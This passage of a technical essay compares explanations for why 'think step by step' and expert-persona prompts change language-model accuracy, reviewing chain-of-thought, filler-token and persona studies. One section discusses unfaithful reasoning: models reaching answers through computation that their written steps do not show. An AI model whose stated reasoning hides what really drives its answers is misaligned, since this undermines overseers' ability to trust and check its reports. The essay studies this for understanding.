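| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
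| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |

The prompt "First," did almost as well as the best wording. It names no expert, doesn't ask for care and contains no advice about arithmetic, but it is very hard to continue a sentence that begins with "First," without listing some steps. The detective prompt added an identity to the original instruction and scored 8.4 points lower. This shows that the gain didn't require a thoughtful character, but not that every identity would hurt, since a detective may be a poor choice for arithmetic.

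However, "Let's think" scored 21 points below "Let's think step by step". Extra computation can't explain that difference without some account of what the model writes. Kojima and colleagues report that different wordings produced quite different kinds of reasoning.

Some of the apparent gains also come from formatting. When the model answered coin-flip questions directly, its accuracy was 12.8% or 53.8%, depending on the phrase the researchers used to ask for the final answer. Accuracy on MultiArith depended much less on the phrase. The sizes of these gains are specific to 2022, since newer models often write out steps without being asked.

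### Where written reasoning helps

If "think step by step" works by adding serial computation, it should help mainly where an answer depends on a chain of intermediate results. The benefit should be broader if the instruction worked by making the model imitate a more careful person, because careful people also do better in law, history and everyday judgment.

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched the papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in all. The average gain from chain of thought was 14.2 percentage points in symbolic tasks (such as following an algorithm), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories combined, average accuracy was 56.8% with written reasoning and 56.1% without, which left plenty of room for improvement.

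They then ran their own tests on 20 datasets and 14 models. Gains from written reasoning reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a harder mathematics set, but were small or absent on questions about common sense, language understanding or reading comprehension. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Sorting questions partly by the model's response is a little circular, since it picks out the cases where the model calculated, but those were still the cases where writing helped.

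The most informative experiment separated planning a solution from executing it. For the mathematics problems, the model first wrote the plan as a short computer program. It then answered directly from the program, traced the program step by step in writing, or passed it to a Python interpreter. The plan alone usually accounted for less than half of the benefit. Tracing the steps added more, and the interpreter did better still in most cases. Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such tools.

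Most of the gain came from carrying out the plan, where intermediate results matter. An expert's advantage should instead appear largely in the plan, since experts differ from patient beginners mostly in knowing how to set up a problem. The Python interpreter improved the answers further, though it doesn't imitate anyone.

The pattern doesn't rule out author simulation on other kinds of questions. Professor Smith's 20-point gain on TruthfulQA came on questions about common misconceptions, where there is usually nothing to calculate. Both effects may be real and apply mostly to different questions.

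There are exceptions to the pattern. Sprague and colleagues found fairly consistent gains on StrategyQA, whose questions combine several facts, and on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries. In the study by Wei and colleagues, writing reasoning before the answer raised LaMDA's score from 59.5% to 85.8% at judging whether statements about sport were plausible. One example has a soccer player catching a pass in an American football championship. The worked reasoning identifies the player's sport and the championship's sport, then compares them. LaMDA scored only 63.0% when the reasoning came after the answer. Writing down relevant facts before comparing them therefore seems to help even when no mathematics is involved.

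### Filler tokens

The row of dots in the study by Wei and colleagues gave the model extra tokens but didn't help. Li and colleagues say their theory explains this. Every dot is the same, so dots can't carry an intermediate result back to the bottom layer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reviews similar results for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, which did no better on common benchmarks with such filler tokens than when answering immediately. It also warns that larger models might behave differently.

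Many recent models answer better when filler text comes before the answer, even without written reasoning. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*, had models answer competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% when the prompt contained filler, such as counting upwards, before the answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 recent models on arithmetic and on multiplying four-digit numbers, and many improved. GPT-5.5 went from 98.5% to 100% on multiplication, while GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either task.

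If a model can do better after counting to 100, the content of the written steps may not be the only thing that matters. Perhaps ordinary chain of thought also helps partly by giving the model more tokens to work over, regardless of their content.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a possible explanation of how filler helps, which supports a broader version of the computation view. A filler token is the same whatever the question, but the model still runs all its layers at that position, where it can attend to the question and store partial results. It can then retrieve those results through attention when it answers. Filler before the question should be useless, because the model can't attend to later tokens.

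*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. On systems of equations, Kimi K2.5 rose from 28.7% to 39.2% after writing 25 dots, and to 45.8% after writing a count to 25. In two other models, the researchers took the information stored at the filler positions for one question and moved it to another question, and the answers moved with it. The stored information therefore affected the answers, so the filler can't have helped only by suggesting a more careful writer.

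Filler lets a model do more calculations in parallel, but unlike written reasoning, it doesn't lengthen the longest chain of dependent calculations. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and plenty of filler can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, the class that already limits a transformer that answers at once. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that filler still lets transformers with limited numerical precision solve some problems they otherwise couldn't. In the example with the boxes, filler might help a model merge many pairs of swaps at the same time, but it would not give the model more rounds of merging.

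Some gains from filler are weak evidence of extra computation. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports improvements of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, mostly in smaller models. But SmolLM, one of the models, did best on one test with added periods and on the other with added line breaks, which looks at least partly like sensitivity to formatting.

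### Reasoning that doesn't drive the answer

A chain of thought can be convincing even if it didn't produce the answer. A model might arrive at the answer to a familiar puzzle immediately, then write a derivation that leads to it. Researchers call written reasoning unfaithful when it misrepresents or leaves out what led to the answer.

The filler experiments show that a model can solve equations of some difficulty while writing only a row of dots. It can presumably do the same while writing a paragraph of plausible reasoning that its answer doesn't depend on. This fits the finding in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that answers don't always depend on the written steps.

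Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought from LaMDA that ended in correct answers on GSM8K, to check whether the reasoning was also correct. They found sound logic in nearly all of them. One exception was a problem about 36 penguins, of which a third go swimming and another third go into a cave. LaMDA worked out that each group has 12 penguins, then gave 12 as the number left without showing any subtraction. Wei and colleagues attributed the correct answer to chance, but LaMDA may have done the subtraction without writing it down, and we can't tell which from the text alone. They also warned that correct answers with wrong reasoning are much more likely in multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, where a guess is often right.

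Most of this is compatible with the computation view. The view requires that when a problem needs more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform, some intermediate results pass through the text, because that is the only way to extend the chain of calculations. The rest of the chain of thought need not accurately report how the model reached its answer. On easier problems, the model may already have its answer before it writes any reasoning, in which case the reasoning contributes nothing. That would also explain why written reasoning helped so little on the commonsense questions that Sprague and colleagues tested.

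A correct answer after correct written reasoning isn't enough to show that the reasoning produced the answer. One way to test this is to change a number in the middle of a written calculation. If the answer changes, the model is using the calculation. If it stays the same, the model either computed the answer some other way or detected the error and disregarded it.

### Imitation of familiar reasoning

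Another objection is that a model writing a chain of thought is still imitating. It was trained on millions of worked solutions and produces text that resembles them. Perhaps the gain comes from following a familiar pattern, and calling it computation overstates what the model is doing.

Several results suggest that patterns matter. Kojima and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned GPT-3 worked examples of multiple-choice commonsense questions and then tested it on MultiArith. It scored 27.0%, compared with 88.2% after arithmetic examples and 78.7% with only "Let's think step by step". The commonsense examples also showed careful reasoning, but of a kind that didn't suit the task. (This counts against a general preference for careful authors as well.)

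In the letters task, Wei and colleagues showed PaLM worked examples with two-word names, then tested it on longer ones. It got 94.8% right with three words and 63.0% with four. A model that could only copy the examples would fail on longer names, so PaLM had learned something more general. But a constant error rate per letter would have lowered accuracy only to about 93% with four words. The much larger fall suggests that the procedure it learned was partly tied to the length of the examples, as one would expect from imitation.

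*Mind Your Step (by Step)* looked for tasks where reasoning in words makes people perform worse, and predicted that chain of thought would harm models on the same tasks. It reports three kinds of failure. In one, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was 36.3% lower than that of GPT-4o without a reasoning prompt. Extra tokens shouldn't lower accuracy if all they add is useful computation. Models may have learned bad habits from human reasoning, or words may be poorly suited to these tasks, for people and models alike.

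The computation and imitation explanations are compatible. A child learns long division by copying a teacher's layout, and the layout still helps the child keep track of remainders. A model can likewise learn from human text which steps to write, and then get a better answer because it can use the results of those steps. In the probability formula, imitation affects which reasoning *z* the model writes, and the computation view explains why writing *z* improves the answer.

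Li and colleagues cite two studies in which worked examples helped even though their reasoning steps were wrong. This fits less well with the idea that models imitate a *better author*. If models inferred the author's skill from the quality of the examples, wrong steps should have lowered accuracy, as buggy code did for Codex. Instead, the examples seem to have shown the model that it should write out intermediate steps, and it could then write better ones itself.

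## The view that both prompts trigger the same habits

If worked examples with wrong steps can help by getting a model to write its own steps, an expert identity might help for the same reason. Math teachers usually explain their answers. A model given that role may therefore write out its working, which could improve its answer without the model imitating anyone cleverer. On this view, "You are a math teacher" and "Think step by step" both trigger the habit of writing out working, which the model learned in training.

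This view mainly explains identity prompts, and it relies on the computation view to explain why writing out reasoning steps helps. It implies that an identity prompt should help on the same tasks as a deliberation instruction, and add little where the model already writes out its steps. If the model has to answer in one word, naming an expert should add nothing. The reasoning should also need to come before the answer, because Wei and colleagues found almost no gain when it came after.

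### A teacher who shows the working

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, tested role prompts on twelve sets of reasoning questions with the mid-2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo. For arithmetic, they told the model that it was an excellent math teacher and that the user was its student. The model replied in character with an offer to help, and they placed this exchange before every question. They compared the resulting answers with those the model gave to the question alone and to the question followed by "Let's think step by step."

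The table shows the percentage of correct answers on six of the twelve sets. In the object task, people swap objects in turn, and the question is who ends up with what. AQuA contains algebra problems with five answer options, and SVAMP contains short arithmetic word problems.

| Task | Did the model write steps unprompted? | Plain | Step by step | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | No | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 |
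| Coin flips | No | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Swapped objects | No | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 |
| AQuA | Yes | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| SVAMP | Yes | 75.3 | 76.3 | 83.8 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 |

On the three tasks where the model didn't write steps on its own, the role added 41 points on average and the instruction added 36. On the other nine, the role added about 3 points and the instruction lowered scores by about 1. The two prompts helped most on the same tasks, as the habit view predicts.

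In one example, the teacher role led the model to work in steps. Asked to join the last letters of "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian", the model answered "saznln" with the plain prompt. With the teacher role, it wrote a numbered line for each name and got "sann", which is correct. With the careful-reasoning instruction, it also wrote steps, but it listed all the letters on one line, included an extra "n" and answered "sannn". The model may have scored higher on this task with the role because it took smaller steps.

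The results on AQuA are harder for the habit view to explain. The model already wrote out steps for these questions, so neither prompt needed to trigger that habit. Out of 254 questions, the model got one more right with the instruction and 26 more with the role. Kong and colleagues think the role leads to more effective reasoning, and they give an example from SVAMP. Robin has 21 packages of gum and 45 packages of candy, with nine pieces in each, and the question asks for the number of pieces of candy. With the plain prompt and with the instruction, the model counted the gum too. With the teacher role, it counted only the candy. Writing more steps doesn't fix that mistake, because the arithmetic was right and the error was including the gum. The teacher's answer set up the problem better, as one would expect from a more competent author.

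However, the competence didn't have to be mathematical. On AQuA, the model scored 60.2% as a mathematician and 59.8% as either a police officer or a farmer, a difference of one question, even though the farmer's prompt was about growing crops. This is easier to explain as an effect of playing any helpful person who takes questions than as an effect of expertise. Similarly, *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* reports that every persona, whatever its expertise, raised the reasoning, coding and science scores of models trained on a reasoning model's output.

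Incompetent roles lowered accuracy, to 51.6% for a careless student and 45.3% for a "math rookie". The prompts for these roles explicitly described the character as making mistakes, so the model may just have been following instructions.

### What the role prompts contained besides a role

For several tasks, the role prompt also described the task. In the last-letters task, the model was a teacher showing students how to make a new word from the last letters of other words. In the object task, it was a recorder who would "fully record the whole process", which is effectively an instruction to deliberate. In the coin task, the model was a coin that always knows which side is up. Training data contains very little text written from a coin's perspective, so author simulation isn't a natural explanation for the rise from 55.2% to 89.4%.

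The model's reply in character also affected accuracy. Kong and colleagues sampled several replies to each role prompt and kept the one they judged most representative and immersive. In the last-letters task, accuracy was 60.8% with the role and task description alone and 84.2% with the chosen reply, which repeated the task. Replacing that reply with general offers of help that didn't mention letters lowered accuracy to between 69.4% and 75.6%, still above the score with no reply. The researchers also tried several versions of the role prompts on the benchmark questions but only one version of the step-by-step instruction, which gives the role prompts an advantage in the comparison.

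When the researchers had the model answer each question ten times and took the most common answer, the role's lead over the instruction fell from 31.0 points to 3.4 on the last-letters task and from 9.9 to 3.1 on AQuA. On these tasks, the two prompts may lead to much the same method, with fewer slips on a single attempt when the model plays a teacher. On the object task, however, the instruction's lead grew from 5.8 points to 16.7.

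Other models gained much less. The role raised accuracy on last letters from 18.8% to 25.8% for Llama-2-70B-Chat and from 2.2% to 5.2% for Vicuna-33B. A cue can trigger only a habit the model already has, and the habit helps only if the model can carry out the steps. The large gains for gpt-3.5-turbo came when tuning had taught the model to show its working for arithmetic but not for letter puzzles. Newer assistants often show their working for both, so a role has less to trigger.

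### Roles and reasoning on twenty models

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, which tested 20 models on seven benchmarks of arithmetic, common sense and reading. Five of the models came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, and the rest were open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt combined both kinds of wording by giving the model an expert role and then telling it to use that expertise to think step by step. Khan and colleagues report that this prompt beat both the plain prompt and "Let's think step by step" in about two thirds of the model-benchmark pairs, with gains of up to 44 points.

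The main results give only the best role prompt for each pairing. Most of the open models were tested with two roles, with the wording before the question, after it or split around it, which makes six role prompts and two baselines. If all eight were equally good, one of the six role prompts would score highest by chance 75% of the time. Similar prompts tend to get similar scores, which would lower that figure, but a success rate of two thirds is still weak evidence that roles help.

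The researchers tested three of the OpenAI models with all eight roles in all three positions. On AQuA, GPT-4.1-mini scored 83.07% with the plain prompt and 85.04% with the step-by-step instruction. Only three of its 24 role prompts scored higher than the instruction, and all three that called it an expert mathematician scored lower than the plain prompt. The main results report its best score, 86.22%, which came from a prompt that called it an expert literacy specialist. For the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the researchers used roles that had scored best with GPT-4o-mini.

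### Whether the answer format explains the largest gain

The gain of 44 points came from Gemma3-12b on AQuA. It scored 20.87% with the plain prompt, 23.23% with the step-by-step instruction and 67.32% with the expert software developer prompt. The first two scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. But the same model solved 86.20% of the GSM8K problems with a plain prompt, so it is unlikely to be capable only of guessing at algebra.

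The scoring may be responsible. Khan and colleagues used a program that records the first text that could be an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E. If a model wrote "Option A gives 12, which is too small" and later chose D, the program would record A. A model that always went through the options in order would score about 20% however well it reasoned, and a prompt that made it state its choice first could raise its score without improving its reasoning.

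The rule can't have worked exactly like this everywhere. The first number in a GSM8K solution usually comes from the question, so models that wrote out their working would have failed nearly every problem. The paper also mentions looking for phrases such as "The answer is", which may have rescued those scores. Still, several results are easier to explain by format than by expertise:

- **Position.** As a "mathematics educator", Gemma3-12b scored 58.66% on AQuA when the role came after the question and 23.23% when the researchers split the wording around it. The claimed expertise was the same.
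- **The wrong expert.** GPT-4o-mini did 10 to 15 points better on AQuA as a literacy specialist than as a mathematician, in all three positions.
- **Scores far below guessing.** Gemma2-9b scored 3.94% on AQuA as a poet. A model that gave any valid letter at random would do much better, so the program probably failed to find an answer in many of its responses.

The researchers also partly controlled for format in a test on MATH, where they told the models how to lay out the answer. The table compares AQuA with the algebra questions in MATH.

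| Model | AQuA: plain | AQuA: step by step | AQuA: best role | MATH algebra: plain | MATH algebra: step by step | MATH algebra: best role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12b | 20.87 | 23.23 | 67.32 | 86.10 | 85.68 | 86.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.32 | 69.29 | 78.74 | 84.92 | 84.92 | 86.10 |
| GPT-4o | 72.44 | 71.65 | 80.31 | 87.53 | 86.86 | 88.15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.31 | 67.72 | 82.68 | 88.12 | 87.87 | 88.54 |

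On MATH algebra, the best role beat the better baseline by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, even though the researchers again reported only the best role prompt. GPT-4.1 had lost 12.6 points on AQuA when told to think step by step, and that loss also almost disappeared on MATH algebra. However, MATH differs from AQuA in other ways, such as having no answer options, and Gemma3-12b's scores on some other MATH topics rose or fell by several points. Format probably explains most of the 44 points, but confirming this would require rescoring the original responses by their final answers. If format does explain them, the role changed a layout habit that affected the score but not the reasoning.

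### Experts and amateurs

Khan and colleagues also replaced the word "expert" with "amateur" for six models on three benchmarks, and the score fell in all 18 cases. Taken alone, this is weak evidence, because they started from each model's best-scoring prompt, and almost any change to such a prompt tends to lower its score. Deleting "expert" without replacing it lowered the score in 15 of the 18 cases.

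Comparing the two altered prompts with each other is fairer, since neither was a winning prompt. The "amateur" prompt did worse than the one with no adjective in 17 of the 18 cases, with a median gap of about 1.4 percentage points. This modestly supports author simulation. The habit view can explain the gap only if amateurs show less of their working, and nobody checked whether the models did so when given the "amateur" prompt.

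The paper's discussion section argues that role prompts are still worthwhile as a cheap alternative to reasoning models. But the researchers tested no reasoning models and list the effect of roles on them as unexplored. They also acknowledge that they didn't run significance tests or examine in depth why roles sometimes lowered accuracy.

### Expert names with and without written steps

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) tested expert identities on GSM8K questions, with and without written reasoning. They wrote 60 system messages, which are general instructions placed before the user's question. Some called the model an expert mathematician or a professor of mathematics, and some added encouragement such as "This will be fun!" Each model answered the questions under every message twice, once giving only a number and once reasoning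 step by step first. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across the 60 messages on 100 questions.

| Model | Number only | Steps first |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 8–11% | 35–44% |
| Llama2-13B | 7–8% | 41–49% |
| Llama2-70B | 16–18% | 62–70% |

When the models answered without writing out steps, no message made much difference, whether or not it named an expert, as the habit view predicts. This result is weaker evidence against author simulation than it seems, because the models may have been unable to solve most of the problems without steps, whoever they were imitating. An expert's name could still matter on questions that a model can answer immediately.

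When told to reason step by step, Llama2-70B scored 70% with the best system message, which called it a professor of mathematics. It scored 68% with a message that named no expert and added "I really need your help!", and 63% with no system message. The test had 100 questions, so the top two scores differed by two questions.

Battle and Gollapudi then used a program called DSPy to have each model search for its own prompts, which were often strange. The highest-scoring prompt for Llama2-70B was a request to plot a course through turbulence and find the source of an anomaly. The answer began as a captain's log with a stardate, as in *Star Trek*. Battle and Gollapudi concluded that an affinity for *Star Trek* can improve the model's mathematical reasoning.

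The scores don't support much of a conclusion, because each prompt did better on the questions used to select it. The *Star Trek* prompt got 66% on the 50 questions used in the search and 52% on 50 others, where the model scored 60% with no system message. The researchers chose the best handwritten message by its score on those other questions, where it got 68%, but it got 44% on the search questions. The model also wrote out steps in every test, so the *Star Trek* prompt can't have helped by getting it to do so.

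Another of the prompts suggests that the literal meaning of a system message may matter little. It told Mistral-7B to add two numbers and report whether the sum was even or odd, a task unrelated to solving word problems. The model scored 39% on 100 questions that the search hadn't used, compared with 35% without a system message.

### Where the three views disagree

All three views can explain why an expert identity or an instruction to reason carefully might raise a score. Their predictions differ more for four other observations.

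| Observation | Better author | Added computation | Same habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's name, with the written steps held fixed | Helps, especially if the field matches | No effect | No effect |
| Further training, first on instructions and then on reasoning | Identity prompts lose their effect once the default author is competent | The instruction helps until the model reasons unprompted | Both prompts lose their effect on a task together, once the model shows its working there |
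| A request to check the answer | Helps if the model imitates a more careful reviewer | Helps if the check does new work, such as solving the problem another way | Helps if training taught the model to find and fix errors |
| Prompts found by automatic search | Descriptions of skilled or careful people | Wordings that lead to useful intermediate steps | Whatever cues the habit, including odd phrases |

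The first observation separates author simulation from the habit and computation views, but it can't separate those two from each other. Training can separate them, at least for an assistant that writes steps for arithmetic but not for letter puzzles. The habit view predicts that both prompts will still help with letter puzzles and that neither will help with arithmetic. The computation view predicts the same for the instruction, but it predicts nothing for the role unless the role also makes the assistant write steps.

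When a model checks its own answers, its mistakes are informative as well as its average gain. A model that imitates a strict reviewer may find fault with correct answers, because strict reviewers usually find something to criticize, whereas one that solves the problem again by another method should mostly change wrong answers.

When a prompt search picks an odd prompt, the result is informative only if the prompt keeps working on new questions. If it does, it matters whether the prompt also works on other models. A good description of an expert should help several models, because any model trained on human writing has learned something about experts, but a phrase that happens to trigger a habit in one model may have no effect on another. Battle and Gollapudi tested each prompt only on the model that had written it, so nobody knows whether the captain's log prompt would have helped other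 models.

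## Whether naming an expert makes tuned assistants more accurate

Tuning already makes a model answer much as a competent professional would, so a prompt that calls it an expert should add little accuracy. Most studies have found little gain, although one of the best known reported a large one at first.

### 162 roles against no role

In *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*, Zheng, Pei and Jurgens (2023) put a sentence such as "You are a lawyer" or "You are talking to your mom" before multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Their 162 roles were 112 occupations and 50 personal relationships. In the first version of the paper, they tested three models on 2,457 questions and reported that adding a role improved performance by at least 20% over the question alone.

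The 2024 revision, retitled *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested nine tuned models on 2,410 questions and reached a different conclusion. Most roles made no significant difference to accuracy, some lowered it, and no single role consistently raised it.

Even the first version contained signs that expertise wasn't responsible for the gain. Prompts that named a friend or coworker did better than prompts that named an occupation, although the questions covered subjects such as law, medicine and engineering. Prompts that described the listener ("You are talking to a fireman") also did better than prompts that gave the model a role. Almost any extra sentence helped, so the plain prompt was probably a poor one for those models, as it was for GPT-3 in the translation tests.

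The revised version did find that models answer more accurately when the named expert matches the question's field, for example when the prompt for a law question names a lawyer rather than a doctor. But the difference was only 0.4 percentage points, or four questions in a thousand.

### Choosing the best role in hindsight

Zheng and colleagues also calculated how a model would score with the best role for each question, chosen after seeing which roles had led to the right answer. It would score far higher than it did without a role. They concluded that for each question, certain roles can lead to the correct answer, and tried to predict which ones.

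One method picked the role most similar in wording to the question. Another identified the question's field, with 78.1% accuracy, and used the role that had worked best in that field. A third trained a classifier to predict which roles would succeed. Most of the methods did only slightly better than choosing a role at random, and for the Qwen model they did worse.

An invented example shows how both results can be true when roles have no effect on ability. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, and each role leads to a separate random guess. Any one role scores about 70%, because a quarter of the guesses are right. If the best of ten roles is picked for each question in hindsight, at least one guess is right on about 94% of the questions the model doesn't know, which brings the score to about 98%. But nobody can choose a role in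 advance that can be expected to do better than 70%.

Real answers vary less between roles than this, so the gain from hindsight is smaller. That gain still mostly measures how easily rewording the prompt changes the model's answers.

The classifier that predicted which roles would succeed seemed to work best for the stronger models, with an F1 score of 0.77 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.34 for FLAN-T5-XXL. This is probably because a strong model answers many questions correctly in any role, so the classifier can score well by predicting that every role will succeed, which doesn't help in choosing one.

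### Lower scores on knowledge questions

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, by Zizhao Hu, Mohammad Rostami and Jesse Thomason, tested personas on MMLU without letting the model write out its reasoning. The researchers gave the model five worked examples and a question, then took as its answer the letter from A to D to which it assigned the highest probability.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 12 personas for the study. Eight were experts, such as a mathematician and a software engineer, and four were general characters, such as a critic and a helpful assistant. Each persona had versions of about 5, 75 and 150 tokens.

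Accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest persona and 66.3% with the longest. Neither the habit view nor the computation view predicts any change when the model can't write steps, and author simulation predicts a small gain at most, so none of the three explains the fall. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recalling facts it learned in pretraining. A longer persona would then interfere more.

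However, their results by model suggest a more general problem. The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions answered correctly. The last two models are versions of Qwen and Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Mistral has no default system prompt to remove.

| Model | Default prompt | Empty system prompt | Average of 12 personas | Matched persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 71.3 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
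| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | – | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 51.5 | 35.1 | 34.4 |

The headline figures seem to come from Qwen2.5-7B. In that model's detailed results, the matched experts scored the same as the default prompt in science (68.3%) and humanities (63.6%). The whole loss came from social sciences and a group of miscellaneous subjects. The researchers had no expert for those two groups, so they used the description of a helpful assistant instead. This seems to contradict the paper's statement that expert personas lowered scores in all four subject groups.

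With the helpful persona, Llama's score in social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but it still scored 68.0% on the miscellaneous subjects. The persona probably disrupted how Llama chose an answer letter, for example by making it choose the same one every time, rather than removing its knowledge of social science. Removing Llama's default prompt alone lowered its score by 4.4 points, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with personas.

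A matched persona also had no consistent advantage over the average of all 12 personas, doing better in two models, worse in two and the same in one. These results show that extra text can disrupt a small model's choice of answer letter, but they are much weaker evidence that claiming expertise damages its knowledge.

### Gains that come with any persona

Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions in eight categories, with a second language model scoring the answers from 1 to 10. Matched experts raised the score for extracting information by 0.65 and for science by 0.60, but lowered it for coding by 0.65. Hu and colleagues argue that personas help with the format and tone a model learns in tuning but harm the recall and logic it learns in pretraining.

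Each category has only ten questions, so the differences could easily be chance. In the detailed results for Qwen2.5-7B, the coding scores have margins of 0.58 without the persona and 1.0 with it, so a fall of 0.65 is unremarkable. In the same results, the gain in extraction is 0.20 rather than 0.65.

For the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, by contrast, every persona, expert in the subject or not, raised the scores for reasoning, coding and science when averaged across both models. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consisted mostly of reasoning, code and science problems. In their account, the models learned to start reasoning in response to any long, structured context, so the persona's identity hardly matters.

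If long contexts triggered reasoning, math scores should have risen too, since solving math problems is mostly reasoning. R1-Llama's math score did rise, from 6.50 to an average of 7.15 across the personas. But R1-Qwen's fell from 8.25 to 7.10, and its science score barely changed (6.33 to 6.41). An empty system prompt, which adds no context, raised R1-Qwen's coding score by 0.70 and lowered its math score by 1.70. Since removing text can change scores this much, their rise with extra text is weak evidence that long contexts trigger reasoning. A direct test would replace the persona with unrelated text of the same length.

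*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) found a similar pattern on questions about Igbo culture. Llama 3.1 8B gained 8.1 to 12.8 points under each of ten personas, and gained the most as a professor. GPT-4o mini gained 1.6 points on average. A third model, with training specific to African languages, started at 93.2% and lost about five or six points under every persona. The paper suggests that a persona pushes Llama to answer more carefully without adding cultural knowledge. The results fit that explanation, but Llama may also have gained because the plain prompt didn't suit it. Either way, the professor persona beat the others by at most 4.7 points, and the rest of Llama's gain didn't depend on which persona it was given.

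### Relevant expertise and irrelevant details

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested the persona's content more systematically, using nine openly available tuned models on 27 tasks in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They argue that relevant expertise should never make a model worse and that a persona's irrelevant details should make no difference.

The first condition mostly held. The persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. The best case was Llama-3.1-70B, which improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. In the worst case, a highly specialized expert persona made Gemma-2-27B worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved.

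Fixed personas such as "You are an expert in math" had no significant effect on average. The significant gains came from narrower expert personas that another model, Gemma-2-27B, generated for each question.

These narrower personas can contain hints. The sample personas include an expert in modular arithmetic, for a question about the remainder when a sum is divided by seven, and an expert in computing the area of a circle, for a question about a pizza. For questions that models had to answer from a passage contradicting well-known facts, the sample persona was an expert in applying information from the text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is an instruction on how to answer. So the gains may come from a second model's analysis of the question, and the same words without "You are an expert in" might help as much, but the study didn't test this.

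Even with the hints, the gains were small. Making the expert more specific, from broad to focused to niche, added 0.8 percentage points per step. Moving the expert's field from unrelated to related to the right one added 0.2 points per step, or 0.4 in all, about the same as the difference Zheng and colleagues found.

Naming an expert tended to help, or at least do no harm, on history questions and on the questions with contradictory passages. On physics and engineering questions, it tended to have no effect or do harm. This is roughly what the computation view would predict, because many physics and engineering questions require a calculation, and naming an expert doesn't complete any of the steps.

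Irrelevant details lowered accuracy more than one would expect. The researchers told the models, for example, that their name was Gustavo or Yumi, or that their favorite color was red. Such details significantly changed accuracy on 14% to 59% of the tasks, and the largest drop was almost 30 points.

Those figures compare no persona with the *worst* of twelve names or six colors, picked in hindsight. The worst of twelve would look bad even if names caused only random variation. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found that names and colors had a significantly negative effect on average, so at least part of the harm is real. Still, a user who gives the model a name will usually lose far less than 30 points. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes helped only the two largest.

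Comparisons between personas are hard to interpret if any sentence about the model's identity slightly lowers accuracy, because an expert persona could then beat a named character and still be no better than a plain prompt. Luz de Araujo and colleagues point out that the 2023 study by Salewski and colleagues had no condition without a persona. That study found that the right expert does better than the wrong one, which shows that models respond to the description but not that the right expert improves on a prompt without a persona.

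### Why it is easier to lower accuracy than to raise it

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also varied the persona's education across six levels, from uneducated to graduate school. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 points per level, or about 3.5 points over the whole range, although the graduate persona didn't fit the trend. Accuracy followed the expected order on most tasks for the larger Llama and Gemma models, but mostly didn't for the Qwen models.

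Explicitly incompetent roles have lowered accuracy more. In the study by Kong and colleagues, a "math rookie" role lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy on algebra problems by about 8 points.

The earlier invented example of expert and ordinary authors shows why a tuned model should lose more accuracy from a bad prompt than it gains from a good one. The tuned model starts at 78%. A perfect expert prompt raises its accuracy to only 80%, while a prompt that moves all the weight to ordinary authors lowers it to 40%. The base model starts at 48%, so the best prompt raises its accuracy by 32 points and the worst lowers it by 8.

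If weak personas lower accuracy and strong ones don't raise it, the model's default is probably already close to the best author it can imitate. A model that scores 70% on MMLU has plenty of room to improve, so the test isn't what limits it. It presumably can't answer most of the remaining questions in any role without more reasoning or knowledge.

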